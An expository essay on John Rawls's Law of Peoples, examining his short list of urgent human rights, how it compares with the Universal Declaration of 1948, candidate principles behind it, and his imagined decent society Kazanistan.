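# Urgent Human Rights as the Limit of Toleration in Rawls's Law of Peoples

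## What Rawls means by toleration and by urgent human rights

John Rawls (1921–2002) was an American political philosopher whose best-known book, *A Theory of Justice* (1971), gives an account of justice within a single democratic society. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he turned to relations between societies and argued that liberal democracies should accept certain nonliberal societies as equals if they keep the peace, consult their members and honor a small class of human rights that he called urgent. This class is much smaller than the set of rights citizens have in a democracy, and it doesn't include a right to vote or to equal freedom of religion. Liberal cosmopolitans, who think international principles must be justified to each person as an equal, not to whole societies, object that Rawls leaves out rights every human being has.

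This disagreement is hard to judge without knowing what Rawls wanted the list for. He is asking how a reasonably just liberal society should conduct its foreign policy (pp. 10, 83). He considers the viewpoint of nonliberal societies because he thinks liberal citizens want some assurance that the principles behind their foreign policy are also reasonable from a decent nonliberal standpoint, not because he wants to prescribe principles of justice for those societies (p. 10). Samuel Freeman warns against reading this as relativism in his chapter *The Law of Peoples*, in *Rawls* (2007). On Freeman's account, Rawls never gave up the view that every society ought to reform itself until it is just by liberal standards, and denied only that it is a liberal government's job to bring this about inside a decent society abroad.

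Rawls had thought about the subject on and off since the late 1980s (p. v). *A Theory of Justice* discusses international law only to settle some questions about just war. In February 1993 he gave an Oxford Amnesty Lecture, published that year as *The Law of Peoples* (1993), but he was never satisfied with it. He wrote the book by reworking three seminars he gave at Princeton in 1995 (p. v). Most of the argument stayed the same, but the wording of the list of rights changed in ways that bear on exactly what it includes.

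### Peoples, states and five kinds of society

Rawls writes about peoples, whereas most theorists of international politics write about states. A people has a common government, members who share sympathies and want to live under that government, and a moral character (pp. 23–25). The moral character matters most. Rawls distinguishes the rational, which is the effective pursuit of one's own ends, from the reasonable, which is a readiness to offer others fair terms and to keep them even when breaking them would be advantageous (p. 35). In the usual theories, states are rational and anxious about power, and they may want territory, glory or converts (p. 28). A people also limits its interests by what is reasonable toward others (p. 29).

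A people also lacks the power to make war in pursuit of policy and the power to do as it likes with the population inside its borders, both of which traditional international law gave to states for three centuries after the Thirty Years' War (pp. 25–27). Human rights enter the theory here as a limit on what a government may do at home.

Rawls then sorts societies into five kinds (pp. 4–5, 63). Liberal peoples are reasonably just constitutional democracies. Decent peoples are not liberal, but they are peaceful, honor human rights, consult their members and follow an idea of the common good. He calls both kinds well-ordered, and together they can form a Society of Peoples, his name for all the peoples that follow the Law of Peoples in dealing with one another. Outlaw states refuse to comply with that law. Some attack their neighbors. Others threaten nobody abroad, but Rawls still counts them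 as outlaws because they violate the human rights of a minority at home (p. 90). Burdened societies face historical, social and economic circumstances that make a well-ordered regime difficult or impossible, and well-ordered peoples have a duty to assist them.

The remaining kind is the benevolent absolutism, a society that honors human rights but gives its members no meaningful part in political decisions. Rawls says on page 4 that such societies honor human rights and on page 63 that they honor "most" of them, then drops the qualification on page 92. Under either wording, the type is useful because it shows that a society can honor human rights and still not qualify as a member.

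### What it is to tolerate a society

By toleration Rawls means more than the ordinary sense of putting up with something. A liberal people that tolerates a nonliberal one refrains from using military, economic or diplomatic sanctions to make it change its ways, and also recognizes that society as an equal member in good standing of the Society of Peoples (p. 59). The recognized society then has obligations, including a duty to justify its actions toward other peoples by reasons those peoples can share.

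Rawls holds that a society's being unjust by liberal standards does not settle whether outsiders may penalize it. He is responding to an argument he expects from fellow liberals, that because nonliberal societies fail to treat persons as truly free and equal, they are always properly subject to some sanction, and foreign policy should gradually make every society liberal. Rawls accepts that nonliberal societies fail in this way but denies that these conclusions follow (p. 60). He thinks nobody can know whether such penalties are justified before working out what principles should govern relations among peoples.

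Rawls adds several reasons for restraint. Withholding respect from a decent people may wound its members and breed resentment. Decent societies can reform themselves, and recognition encourages reform, while contempt may stifle it. If liberal democracy is superior, as Rawls believes, liberals should have enough confidence in it to expect that a decent society treated with respect will come to see its advantages (pp. 61–62). These reasons are partly predictions about how societies behave, and Rawls offers no evidence for them at this point. He also argues, independently of these predictions, that decent societies have institutional features that deserve respect in themselves (pp. 83–84).

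Toleration in this sense still allows criticism. Citizens of a liberal society may object to a decent society's institutions on any grounds they like (p. 84), and Freeman adds that they may boycott it. Toleration restricts what governments may do. Rawls thinks it unreasonable for a liberal people even to offer subsidies as an incentive to liberalize, although private persons may raise money for that purpose (p. 85).

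### How liberal and decent peoples reach the same principles

Rawls looks for the principles that should govern relations among peoples by using the original position, a thought experiment from his earlier work in which representatives choose principles without knowing the facts that would bias them. He first applies it to a single society. Representatives of its citizens choose principles of justice for that society without knowing, for instance, which religion or philosophy the people they represent hold. They choose a liberal conception of justice.

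Rawls then runs the experiment again one level up, with representatives of liberal peoples. They do not know the size of their people's territory or population, its relative strength, its natural resources or its level of economic development (pp. 32–33). They know that they represent liberal societies, and they want what such societies need: independence, security, the well-being of their citizens, free institutions, and respect from other peoples as an equal (pp. 34–35). Rawls holds that they would accept eight principles, which he takes largely from the history of international law (p. 37). In paraphrase:

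1. Each people respects the freedom and independence of the others.
2. Peoples keep their treaties and undertakings.
3. Peoples are equals, and are parties to whatever agreements bind them.
4. Peoples do not intervene in one another's affairs.
5. Peoples may fight in self-defense but may not start wars for other reasons.
6. Peoples honor human rights.
7. Peoples observe certain limits in how they conduct a war.
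8. Peoples assist others whose unfavorable conditions prevent a just or decent regime.

The fourth principle has exceptions for outlaw states and grave violations of human rights (p. 37). The eighth, a duty of assistance, was added to the list in the book. Rawls discussed this duty in the lecture but left it off his list of seven principles.

The representatives debate how to interpret these eight principles rather than choosing them from a menu of rival theories, as the parties do in the domestic case. They reflect on the advantages of equality among peoples and see no reason to depart from it (p. 41). They would reject a principle of maximizing total welfare, since no people will accept hardship because another people gains more (p. 40). They would also reject the old rule that a state may go to war for its own interests, because liberal peoples have no use for it (pp. 41–42). Freeman reports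 that critics find the lack of a menu question-begging, above all because it keeps a principle of global economic distribution from being considered.

In the last step, representatives of decent peoples meet separately, under the same kind of ignorance. Rawls argues that they would endorse the same eight principles (p. 69). Their peoples do not wage aggressive war, so they accept an arrangement that treats all peoples alike. They want security, independence and trade, and they see the point of mutual assistance. Their own ideas of the common good lead them to protect the human rights of the people they represent. Rawls sees no inconsistency in a society that treats its members unequally claiming equal treatment for itself. He compares this to a government consulting the Catholic and Congregational churches as equals, although only the Catholic church is hierarchical (p. 69).

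Liberal and decent peoples never negotiate with each other, so the eight principles are not a bargain between them. Freeman makes this point against readers who suspect that liberal peoples gave up liberal rights abroad in exchange for not having to share their wealth. The same principles would hold in a world of only liberal peoples.

Still, the agreement establishes less about human rights than it may appear to. A people counts as decent only if it already honors them, so its representatives can be expected to endorse the sixth principle. That principle also does not specify which rights it covers. Rawls states it on page 37 but lists the rights only on page 65, where he describes decent peoples. The content of the list therefore depends on two further judgments, whether a nonliberal society of this kind is possible and whether liberal citizens should find it acceptable. Rawls conjectures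 that most reasonable citizens would find it acceptable, but he leaves the reader to judge (p. 67).

The agreement resembles in form what Rawls calls an overlapping consensus, a phrase he keeps for domestic justice. There it describes citizens of different religions and philosophies who all affirm one political conception of justice, each from within their own doctrine (pp. 16, 32). Unlike a truce, such a consensus does not depend on a balance of power. Peoples can likewise affirm human rights for different reasons. A liberal people can see them as part of the rights of free and equal citizens. A people that regards persons first as members of groups can see them as what members need to carry out their duties and cooperate with one another (p. 68). Neither has to accept the other's reasons or agree that human beings have equal worth in the eyes of God.

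### The short list

Rawls enumerates the rights in a single sentence on page 65. They are:

- a right to life, by which he means the means of subsistence and security;
- a right to liberty, which covers freedom from slavery, serfdom and forced occupation, and also enough liberty of conscience to ensure freedom of religion and thought;
- a right to property, meaning personal property;
- formal equality, the rule that similar cases receive similar treatment.

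Some of these rights cover more than their names suggest, and others less. Subsistence includes a minimum of economic security, which many older lists of liberties omit, because people need some material means to make sensible use of any liberty (p. 65). Liberty of conscience need not be equal. One religion may dominate the government, and the law may bar members of other faiths from certain positions (p. 65), so long as no religion is persecuted and all can be practiced in peace and without fear (p. 74). Formal equality requires officials to apply rules consistently. A court violates it by applying a rule to one person and waiving it for another in the same situation, but a rule that gives different groups different rights is compatible with formal equality if officials apply it evenly.

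Rawls begins the sentence with "among," so he does not present the list as complete. He later calls human rights a "special class of urgent rights" and gives three examples: nobody is held as a slave or serf, people have some liberty of conscience, though not necessarily an equal one, and ethnic groups are safe from mass murder and genocide (p. 79). The list on page 65 does not name genocide, though security of life plainly covers it. Rawls adds that reasonable liberal peoples and decent peoples condemn violations of these rights equally. The urgency of a right, in his sense, therefore depends partly on who can recognize the right, as well as on how badly its violation hurts people.

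In the 1993 lecture, Rawls included freedom of association and a right to emigrate among the human rights. His 1999 list omits both, though a decent hierarchical society must still allow and assist emigration (p. 74). Freeman, summarizing the book, gives a longer list that includes freedom of movement, freedom of expression and association, fair trials and protection against self-incrimination. Part of the difference comes from a footnote in which Rawls sorts the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights (p. 80). Readers who start from a summary like Freeman's will think Rawls recognizes more human rights than he lists on page 65.

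Rawls singles out these rights because he thinks they are necessary conditions of any system of social cooperation; where a regime regularly violates them, there is only command by force (p. 68). Freeman contrasts them with the right to vote. Denying people the vote is a serious injustice by liberal standards, but they can still take part in a common life and pursue their own good, which people whom a regime enslaves, starves or tortures cannot do. The test is meant to identify the minimum for a society to count as a cooperative arrangement at all, not to describe a just society.

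### Three roles, and what the list cannot do alone

Rawls gives these rights three roles (p. 80). First, a society's political institutions and legal order are decent only if the society fulfills the rights. Second, fulfilling them is enough to make forceful intervention by other peoples unjustified, whether through diplomatic and economic sanctions or, in grave cases, military force. Third, the rights limit pluralism among peoples, meaning how far societies may differ and still be acceptable.

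Rawls's claim on page 80 that honoring human rights bars intervention needs a qualification. A state could respect every right on the list at home and still invade its neighbor, and the neighbor could certainly fight back. His formula on page 92 is safer because it gives the right of self-defense to any society that is nonaggressive and honors human rights.

A society that respects the listed rights and is peaceful is not necessarily a member in good standing. Rawls calls the list a "necessary, though not sufficient" standard (p. 80). A decent people must also give its members a hearing through some form of consultation, and its judges and officials must sincerely and not unreasonably believe that the law serves a common good. A benevolent absolutism respects the rights and so has a claim against forceful interference, but it is not well-ordered, because its members have no real say. It can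 therefore claim the restraint that is one part of toleration, but not the recognition as an equal that is the other. The short list is not Rawls's whole account of what an acceptable government owes its people, though both admirers and critics of the book can easily treat it that way.

All three roles concern relations between organized societies. Rawls therefore has a reason to keep his list short that has little to do with how much the omitted rights matter, since every right he added would give outsiders another ground for sanctions and, in grave cases, for force. That reason may carry little weight where nobody is proposing to invade or blockade anyone. People also look for a minimum that no local law, custom or instruction may override in other settings, such as the design of AI systems used under very different governments. Is a list made for the foreign policy of liberal peoples a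 good minimum for anything else?

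## The Universal Declaration of 1948: which articles Rawls keeps and which he leaves out

The best-known list of human rights is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the United Nations General Assembly adopted in Paris on 10 December 1948. Its 30 articles range from bans on slavery and torture to a right to periodic holidays with pay. In a footnote to his account of what human rights are for, Rawls sorts some of these articles into those that state "human rights proper" and those that do not (p. 80, n. 23). The footnote is his fullest indication of which rights he means, but it doesn't match the short list on page 65.

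The UN General Assembly proclaimed the *Universal Declaration of Human Rights* as a "common standard of achievement" that every people and nation should work toward. A government can fall short of such a standard for decades without losing anyone's recognition. Rawls uses his list differently, to identify rights whose violation deprives a society of its good standing and may, in grave cases, expose it to force (pp. 80–81). He can therefore leave an article out and still think that governments should aim at it.

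### How note 23 sorts the articles

Rawls counts Articles 3 to 18 as human rights proper, "pending certain questions of interpretation," and gives Article 3 (life, liberty and security) and Article 5 (torture) as examples. He adds a second class of rights that follow obviously from these, which includes the extreme cases covered by the conventions on genocide (1948) and apartheid (1973). He says the two classes make up the human rights connected with the common good. He describes some other articles, such as Article 1, as liberal aspirations. Others, such as Article 22 on social security and Article 23 on equal pay, seem to him to presuppose particular institutions.

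The table compares the whole Declaration with both of Rawls's statements. The last column involves some judgment because Rawls did not cite article numbers in his short list.

| Article | Subject | Note 23 (p. 80) | Short list (p. 65) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Equal dignity and rights; reason and conscience | Liberal aspiration | Absent |
| 2 | Rights without distinction of race, sex, religion or other status | No mention | Absent |
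| 3 | Life, liberty, security of person | Human rights proper | Present |
| 4 | Freedom from slavery and servitude | Human rights proper | Present |
| 5 | Freedom from torture and cruel punishment | Human rights proper | Implicit in security |
| 6 | Recognition as a person before the law | Human rights proper | Implicit at most |
| 7 | Equality before the law; protection against discrimination | Human rights proper | Formal equality only |
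| 8–11 | Legal remedies, freedom from arbitrary arrest, fair trial, presumption of innocence | Human rights proper | Partly implicit in formal equality |
| 12 | Privacy, family, home, correspondence, reputation | Human rights proper | Absent |
| 13 | Movement within a country; leaving and returning | Human rights proper | Absent, but see p. 74 on emigration |
| 14–15 | Asylum; nationality | Human rights proper | Absent |
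| 16 | Free consent to marriage; equal rights of spouses | Human rights proper | Absent |
| 17 | Property, alone or with others | Human rights proper | Personal property |
| 18 | Thought, conscience and religion, including a change of religion | Human rights proper | A sufficient measure, possibly unequal |
| 19 | Opinion and expression | No mention | Freedom of thought only |
| 20 | Peaceful assembly and association | No mention | Absent |
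| 21 | Part in government, access to public service, elections | No mention | Absent |
| 22 | Social security | Presupposes institutions | Minimum economic security |
| 23 | Work, free choice of employment, equal pay, unions | Presupposes institutions | Freedom from forced occupation only |
| 24 | Rest and leisure | No mention | Absent |
| 25 | Adequate standard of living | No mention | Subsistence |
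| 26 | Education | No mention | Absent |
| 27 | Cultural life and science | No mention | Absent |
| 28–30 | A suitable social order; duties; limits on rights | No mention | Absent |

Since Rawls offers Articles 1, 22 and 23 only as examples, he presumably thinks the articles he does not mention fit one of the same two descriptions. Article 2 goes naturally with Article 1, and Articles 24 to 27 with 22 and 23. Articles 19 to 21 are harder to place. Katzer (2022), in *Rawls's List of Human Rights and Self-Determination of Peoples*, counts Articles 1, 2 and 21 and the full freedom of expression in Article 19 among the commitments Rawls leaves out.

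Rawls sets aside Article 1, which states that human beings are born equal in dignity and endowed with reason and conscience. He does not want human rights to depend on any claim that people have equal worth, or that their moral and intellectual powers entitle them to rights, because many decent peoples might reject such claims as liberal or Western (p. 68). His silence about Article 2 has larger consequences. That article entitles everyone to all the other rights without distinction of sex, religion, birth and so on. If Article 2 applies, Article 18 requires an equal liberty of conscience, which Rawls does not demand.

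The point about institutions is weaker, because Rawls keeps Article 8, which requires national tribunals, and Article 10, which requires an independent court. Perhaps he means institutions that a decent society could do without. The point fits Article 23 well enough, since equal pay for equal work has little application where few people work for wages, but it fits Articles 25 and 26 badly, since every society has to feed its members and teach its children somehow.

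### Where Articles 3 to 18 and the short list disagree

The short list on page 65 is open-ended, and much of what note 23 adds fits it easily. Protection from torture or arbitrary arrest, for example, is an obvious addition, but four articles are harder to fit.

Article 7 protects everyone against discrimination. Rawls's formal equality offers much less, since it allows rules that treat groups differently. The two could be reconciled by keeping only Article 7's words about equality before the law, but this would omit its protection against discrimination that violates the Declaration, including Article 2.

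The right to privacy in Article 12 is more an omission from Rawls's list than a conflict with it. The list, on page 65, doesn't cover the home or the mail, and this matters most where a government with an established religion takes an interest in what people read and how they pray in private.

Article 16 gives men and women a right to marry without any limitation due to religion, and "equal rights as to marriage, during marriage and at its dissolution." Some religious legal systems restrict marriage between faiths or give a husband easier access to divorce than a wife. Formal equality permits such rules, but it is hard to see how any interpretation of Article 16 could allow them.

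Article 18 includes the freedom to change one's religion and to practice and teach it in public. The inequality of conscience Rawls usually has in mind is exclusion from high office, as in Kazanistan, his imagined Muslim society. This exclusion doesn't clearly breach Article 18, but it does breach Article 2 and the guarantee of equal access to public service in Article 21, both outside the range of articles he endorses. Conversion is a more serious problem for him because, where he explains liberty of conscience, he doesn't say whether a member of the established religion may leave it.

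Apartheid raises a similar difficulty. Rawls treats the wrong that the 1973 convention addresses as an obvious violation of the rights in Articles 3 to 18. That inference is easy if he keeps Article 7, but it fails if he requires only formal equality, because a state can write statutes that assign rights by race and then apply them evenly. Rawls could still condemn apartheid for its violence and forced labor, but that would give him no objection to a milder regime that kept the racial classifications and ended these abuses.

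Rawls's short list goes further than note 23 in one respect, by including subsistence and economic security. The Declaration places these in Articles 22 and 25, outside the range Rawls endorses. He includes them by reading the right to life as a right to the means of life, though the Declaration covers living standards in a separate article.

It seems better to follow page 65 wherever equality is at stake, and to use note 23 for rights that do not depend on equality, such as fair trial. Taken literally, note 23 would require a decent people to give wives and husbands equal rights. That would make Rawls's view much more demanding, and part of the complaint that his list is too thin would no longer apply. But he allows for an unequal liberty of conscience in at least four places (pp. 65, 70, 74, 79), and a hedged footnote is weak evidence against them. Following page 65 on equality does mean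 relying heavily on the footnote's "questions of interpretation" to remove the demand for equal treatment from Articles 7, 16 and 18.

David Reidy, a defender of Rawls whose view Katzer discusses, thinks the omissions need not trouble supporters of the Declaration. He argues that Rawls lists the rights that bind states whether or not they consent, whereas most rights in international treaties bind only the states that have accepted them. One can therefore accept a short list of the first kind and a long list of the second. Katzer replies that practice blurs this distinction, since governments press others to sign treaties and comply with them, and some donors consider human rights when they distribute aid. Rawls could hardly approve of these practices, because he objects even to subsidies that encourage a decent people to liberalize (p. 85). Reidy's distinction still shows that Rawls does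 not object to a decent people voluntarily accepting the longer list.

### What changed after the 1993 lecture

In the 1993 lecture, Rawls gives two main versions of the list. He first names life, liberty, personal property and formal equality, in nearly the words he later used in the book. Turning to religion, he adds a measure of liberty of conscience and a right of emigration as human rights too. A few pages later he lists life and security, personal property, "the elements of the rule of law," a certain liberty of conscience, freedom of association, and emigration.

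By 1999 Rawls had made liberty of conscience part of the right to liberty. His list no longer named the rule of law and relied on formal equality to cover it, although Articles 8 to 11 fit the older phrase better. The list also omitted emigration, but that right still appears on page 74 of the book and in Article 13, which Rawls endorses and which includes a right to leave any country. He adds that the right to emigrate can have a point even if no one has a right to be accepted elsewhere as an immigrant (p. 74, n. 15). This is slightly at odds with his endorsement of Article 14, on asylum.

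Freedom of association lost more protection, because Article 20, which protects it, also falls outside the range in note 23. Rawls gives no reason for the change. The change is surprising because people in his decent hierarchical society take part in politics through the groups they belong to (pp. 64, 72). If officials hear people only as members of groups, much depends on who may form one. Rawls may have thought the consultation requirement already covered this.

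Rawls also changed his argument for the list. In 1993 he tried to derive human rights from two features of a legal system: it imposes genuine moral duties on everyone, and its officials sincerely and reasonably believe that it serves the common good. He argued that officials could not reasonably believe this while the law allowed people to be enslaved or killed. Respect for human rights thus followed from having a legitimate legal order. In the book he makes it a separate requirement and lists it first (p. 65). He repeats the remark about what officials can reasonably believe, but his idea of the common good now already "assigns human rights to all members of a people" (p. 66). The remark therefore can't explain which rights those are, and the list needs support from somewhere else.

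### What principle selects the rights

Rawls's short list differs from *jus cogens*, the norms of international law that states may not set aside even by agreement. These norms roughly cover the worst things governments do. Lawyers disagree about which norms qualify, but Katzer gives the usual candidates: bans on genocide, crimes against humanity, slavery, torture, racial discrimination and apartheid, and the basic rules of humanitarian law. He notes that Rawls goes beyond these by including liberty of conscience and personal property. Rawls's list also protects less in one respect, because the formal equality it includes does not rule out racial discrimination.

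A principle that explains Rawls's list would have to include subsistence and personal property but exclude free expression and education. Rawls and his readers suggest at least four such principles.

#### Conditions of social cooperation

Rawls suggests that human rights are necessary conditions of any system of social cooperation (p. 68). This accounts well for the rights to life and security and the freedom from slavery. It also accounts for subsistence, at least where a regime lets people starve who could be fed. It accounts less well for personal property, since members of a monastery may own next to nothing and still cooperate willingly under rules they accept. Perhaps a whole society could not live like this for long, but that is a claim about human psychology that Rawls does not argue for.

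Rawls thinks that officials who refuse to hear objections because they consider the objectors incompetent run a paternalistic regime and not a decent consultation hierarchy (p. 72). Some freedom to express objections seems at least as close to the idea of cooperation as owning one's own tools, but he makes it a part of decency and not a human right. A benevolent absolutism can therefore deny this freedom and still honor human rights. People have cooperated without schooling for most of history, so the test can leave it out, although Rawls does expect members of a decent society to be capable of moral learning (p. 71).

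Katzer raises a more general objection. The importance of cooperation is a good reason to protect the conditions that make it possible, but it doesn't show that human rights should protect nothing else.

#### Rights that other rights depend on

In a footnote on page 65, Rawls cites Henry Shue's *Basic Rights* (1980) and a book by R. J. Vincent, and reports that both treat subsistence rights as basic. He agrees, because people need economic means to make good use of property or of any liberty. Generalized, his reasoning would give another principle, that a right is urgent if people need it to use their other rights.

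The principle directly supports a right to subsistence, and almost as directly a right to physical security. It doesn't support a right to personal property, which Rawls's argument treats as one of the things people need means to use. Education is harder to exclude. A person who cannot read a contract or a court summons will struggle to use property or legal protection intelligently, so elementary education looks like an all-purpose means, much as income does. Rawls says elsewhere that problems of population pressure can be resolved once women have equal political participation and assured education (p. 9). There is a similar case for free expression, since people who are forbidden to complain have difficulty defending any other right. However, Rawls uses the argument to defend one item on the list and never claims that it explains the rest.

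#### The self-determination of peoples

Katzer thinks the best explanation is a value that Rawls mentions several times but barely develops. Rawls holds that it is good for people to be attached to their own culture and to take part in its public life, and that this is a reason to leave a people significant room to determine its own affairs (p. 61). On Katzer's reconstruction, a liberal people cares about justice everywhere, which gives it a reason to promote the full list of liberal rights abroad. But it should also recognize the worth of other peoples' attachment to their political practices, even when those practices are unequal. Rawls judges that the second consideration can outweigh the first, but not when a society fails to protect the good of its own members, because their good is what makes self-determination valuable.

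This gives Rawls a reason to stop, which the other principles lack, and that reason does not depend on the danger of war. Katzer doubts the explanation that the list is short because every right on it could justify the use of force. Rawls says only that honoring the rights rules out forceful intervention, which does not imply that every violation permits it, and it is implausible that outsiders could justifiably use force to secure the practice of a particular religion. However, Rawls also writes that a state that violates these rights may face forceful sanctions and even intervention "in grave cases" (p. 81). This counts somewhat against Katzer, though the qualification leaves room for violations that never become grave enough.

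Self-determination does less to explain which rights belong on the list. Katzer's reconstruction relies again on social cooperation and the list itself to say when a society protects its members' good, so the puzzle about personal property remains. If anything, the value of self-determination favors including expression and education, because attachment to a culture counts for more when people know something of the alternatives and are free to complain. Rawls can reply that a people's loyalty may be real even without this knowledge and freedom, but an outsider would have difficulty telling whether people who stay silent are loyal.

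Katzer accepts the argument only in part. The right of self-determination is usually understood to protect a society from coercion, but Rawls's argument requires it to rule out even friendly incentives. Existing human rights law mostly works without force, so a longer list of rights would leave each state in control of its own institutions. Liberal peoples might even welcome some outside oversight as insurance against antiliberal movements at home. Pietro Maffettone answers that international standards would take the interpretation of basic liberties partly out of each people's democratic process, and that planning for such movements brings nonideal problems into ideal theory. Katzer concludes that neither Rawls's balance nor a preference for a longer list is unreasonable. That seems right, but Rawls needs a stronger conclusion to show that liberal peoples should not ask for more.

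#### An overlapping consensus

Perhaps the list contains whatever rights peoples with very different beliefs can all support. Herr's defense of Rawls in *Overlapping consensus view of human rights* (2022) centers on this idea. Herr argues that for respect for human rights to be stable, Rawls's theory needs an overlapping consensus among peoples as well as the one among citizens. The protection of human rights must then fit, as a module, into each decent people's own religious or moral doctrine.

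Rawls bases this proposal on a claim about culture. In 1993 he described his human rights as "politically neutral"; in the book he says that they are not peculiarly liberal or special to the Western tradition, and "not politically parochial" (p. 65). He relies here on the view that persons are members of groups first, and the main philosopher he cites for it is Hegel, an odd choice for a point about non-Western traditions. The worry that human rights are parochial is older than the Declaration. The American Anthropological Association's *1947 Statement on Human Rights* (1947) refers to peoples "denied the right to live in terms of their own cultures." The United Nations, by contrast, presents the Declaration's values as universal across cultures and regions.

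Katzer shows that the charge of parochialism is little help in deciding which rights to include. If a parochial norm is one that only some political traditions have accepted, Rawls is open to the charge too, because he applies his list to every society whatever its traditions. If it is a norm that people extend to the whole world without adequate reflection, a long list is not parochial provided its supporters have considered the reasons for and against it.

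Herr at least tests the claim on a real tradition, asking whether Islamic doctrine can support the shorter list. Herr reports that many Muslims have seen the Declaration as a Western cultural invasion or found its secular foundation alienating. Drawing on the legal scholar Khaled Abou El Fadl, Herr answers that premodern jurists protected religion, life, intellect, lineage or honor, and property as necessities. This supports property better than any of the other principles does. Herr grants that no core Islamic text contains a developed doctrine of human rights, and claims only that suitable reinterpretation makes the list a workable approximation to Islamic values.

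The same evidence supports more than Rawls's list. On Abou El Fadl's account, the value Islam places on the human intellect implies minimum standards of physical and intellectual well-being, with guaranteed freedom of conscience, expression and assembly. This covers Articles 19 and 20 and arguably some education. Herr also mentions Abdullahi An-Na'im, who finds support for equality between the sexes and between religions in Muhammad's earlier teachings at Mecca. A consensus could extend as far as Article 2 if reinterpretation is allowed, but it might not include liberty of conscience if only settled doctrine counts. Herr cites a view that Islamic law permits dissenting belief as long as nobody expresses it publicly to convert others, which falls short of Article 18.

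A consensus also depends on who takes part. Peter Jones objects that a list acceptable to everyone would be too meager to be worth having. Herr replies that only well-ordered peoples take part. But a people counts as well-ordered only if it already honors Rawls's list, so the agreement must include every right on that list, and nothing in the method stops it from including more. Herr recognizes this circularity and looks to religious doctrine for independent support. Islamic doctrine provides some, but it supports a longer list than the one Herr set out to defend.

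Rawls might answer that he never promised a single principle. He says that his criteria for decency do not follow from any definition (p. 67), and that one can only list the criteria for such ideas and see whether the results seem right on reflection (p. 87). Two of the explanations together give the most plausible account of his list. Cooperation explains why most of the rights are on it, and self-determination explains why it is short. They do not explain well why Rawls includes personal property or why he excludes free expression and education. On those points the list reflects a judgment about which nonliberal societies liberal citizens should be willing to accept.

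## Kazanistan: an imagined people that keeps the list without being liberal

Kazanistan is an idealized Muslim society that Rawls invented to show how a people might honor human rights, consult its members and live at peace without being liberal (pp. 75–78). He doesn't claim that it exists or that it is perfectly just. He asks whether one can coherently imagine such a society and whether, if it existed, liberal peoples should tolerate it (p. 75, n. 16).

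Kazanistan's law does not separate church and state. Islam is the favored religion, and only Muslims may hold the higher political and judicial offices or influence the government's main decisions, including foreign policy. Non-Muslims keep most other civic rights and practice their religions without fear. The government encourages them to keep their own cultural life and to take part in that of the wider society (p. 76). Their families have lived there for generations, some since conquests long ago and others since the country admitted them as immigrants. Hoping to strengthen their loyalty, the government lets them serve in the armed forces and rise to high command. In Rawls's story the policy works, and the minorities have supported the government in times of danger (pp. 76–77).

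This tolerance has a religious basis. Rawls models the rulers' outlook on a doctrine found in Islam some centuries ago, which held that God wills the differences between religions and that only God may punish wrong belief (p. 76, n. 17). He mentions the Ottoman Empire, which tolerated Jews and Christians, as a partial precedent. Kazanistan's theologians also interpret jihad as a spiritual and moral duty rather than a military one, which helps explain why its rulers have never sought an empire.

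### The criteria of decency

Rawls designed Kazanistan to meet two criteria that any decent hierarchical people must satisfy (pp. 64–67). One concerns conduct abroad. The society has no aggressive aims, pursues its ends through diplomacy and trade, and respects the political order of other societies, including their religious and civil liberties. The other concerns conduct at home and has three parts:

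- The legal system secures human rights for all members of the people.
- The law imposes genuine moral duties on everyone in the territory. Members can see these duties as fitting their shared idea of justice, and not as mere orders backed by force.
- Judges and other officials sincerely and not unreasonably believe that a common good idea of justice guides the law. They show this by defending its commands in public, with the courts as a forum.

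A common good idea of justice takes into account what the society regards as the fundamental interests of everyone in it (p. 67). This idea differs from a national goal, which a decent people may pursue as a whole, but only within the limits its consultation procedure sets (p. 71). Kazanistan has "special priorities" instead of a single goal, and one of them is to be a decent Muslim people that respects its religious minorities (p. 77).

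The consultation hierarchy is the institution that is supposed to protect these interests. Rawls takes the reasoning behind it from Hegel, who thought that people belong first to estates, corporations and associations. On this view, citizens who vote as isolated individuals tend to think mainly of their private economic concerns, whereas people who vote as members of a group consider the broader interests of political life (p. 73). Kazanistan's hierarchy comes close to satisfying six guidelines (p. 77), which in paraphrase are:

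1. The government consults every group.
2. Every member of the people belongs to a group.
3. Each group has a representative body, and that body includes at least some of the group's own members, who share its fundamental interests.
4. The rulers make the final decision, but they must weigh the views of every body they consulted, and officials must justify the decision if called upon.
5. The decision follows the country's special priorities.
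6. Those priorities fit into an overall scheme of cooperation whose fair terms are explicit.

Members may dissent at some point in this process, often when a group chooses its representatives. The government must give a conscientious reply, and dissenters who remain unsatisfied may protest again if they explain why (p. 72). But dissent must stay within the basic framework of the common good idea of justice. Jenkins (2005), in *Being Liberal Abroad*, a defense of Rawls, compares a women's rights group in Kazanistan to the Muslim Women's League, an American organization that argues for women's freedom and equality from the values of Islam. Such arguments have succeeded in Kazanistan, where judges agreed that existing norms conflicted with the country's own idea of the common good, and important reforms in the rights and role of women followed (p. 78). Where a group has long suffered oppression,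 Rawls suggests filling most of the seats on its representative body with people whose rights the society had violated (p. 75).

Rawls does not explain how Kazanistan's rulers come to power, who appoints its judges, or who decides which groups exist. *Political Liberalism, Western History, and the Conjectural Non-West* argues more generally that Rawls usually begins from the institutions of modern states but abandons this approach when he turns to decent societies. The missing details matter because consultation can serve very different purposes. Rawls notes that in Islamic political institutions it often allowed the caliph to obtain a commitment of loyalty or to gauge the strength of the opposition (p. 72, n. 12).

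Finally, Rawls calls assisted emigration essential because religious freedom may be unequal (p. 74), and adds that the right to emigrate should not be "merely formal" for religious minorities (p. 74, n. 15).

### How much of the protection comes from the short list

Most of Kazanistan's attractive features do not come from the rights listed on page 65. The table separates the features those rights secure from those the other conditions of decency add and those specific to Kazanistan.

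| What members of Kazanistan have | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Subsistence, security, personal property, freedom from forced occupation | Short list (p. 65) |
| Practice of a minority religion without persecution | Short list, with the explanation on p. 74 |
| A hearing through a group before the rulers decide | Consultation (pp. 71–72, 77) |
| A reasoned reply to dissent and a chance to renew it | Consultation (p. 72) |
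| Officials who defend the law in public | Officials' good faith (p. 67) |
| Help with emigration | Separate condition (p. 74) |
| Access to high military command for minorities | Kazanistan's own policy (p. 76) |
| Freedom from social contempt for minorities | Kazanistan's own customs (p. 76) |
| Reforms in the rights and role of women | Kazanistan's own history (p. 78) |

The last three rows create a difficulty for Rawls's method. He wants readers to approve of every people that meets his criteria, but his example exceeds them. A reader who accepts Kazanistan might hesitate over a neighboring country that kept non-Muslims out of the officer corps, looked down on them socially and left women's legal position as it was, even though that country could still count as decent if it honored the listed rights and answered objections.

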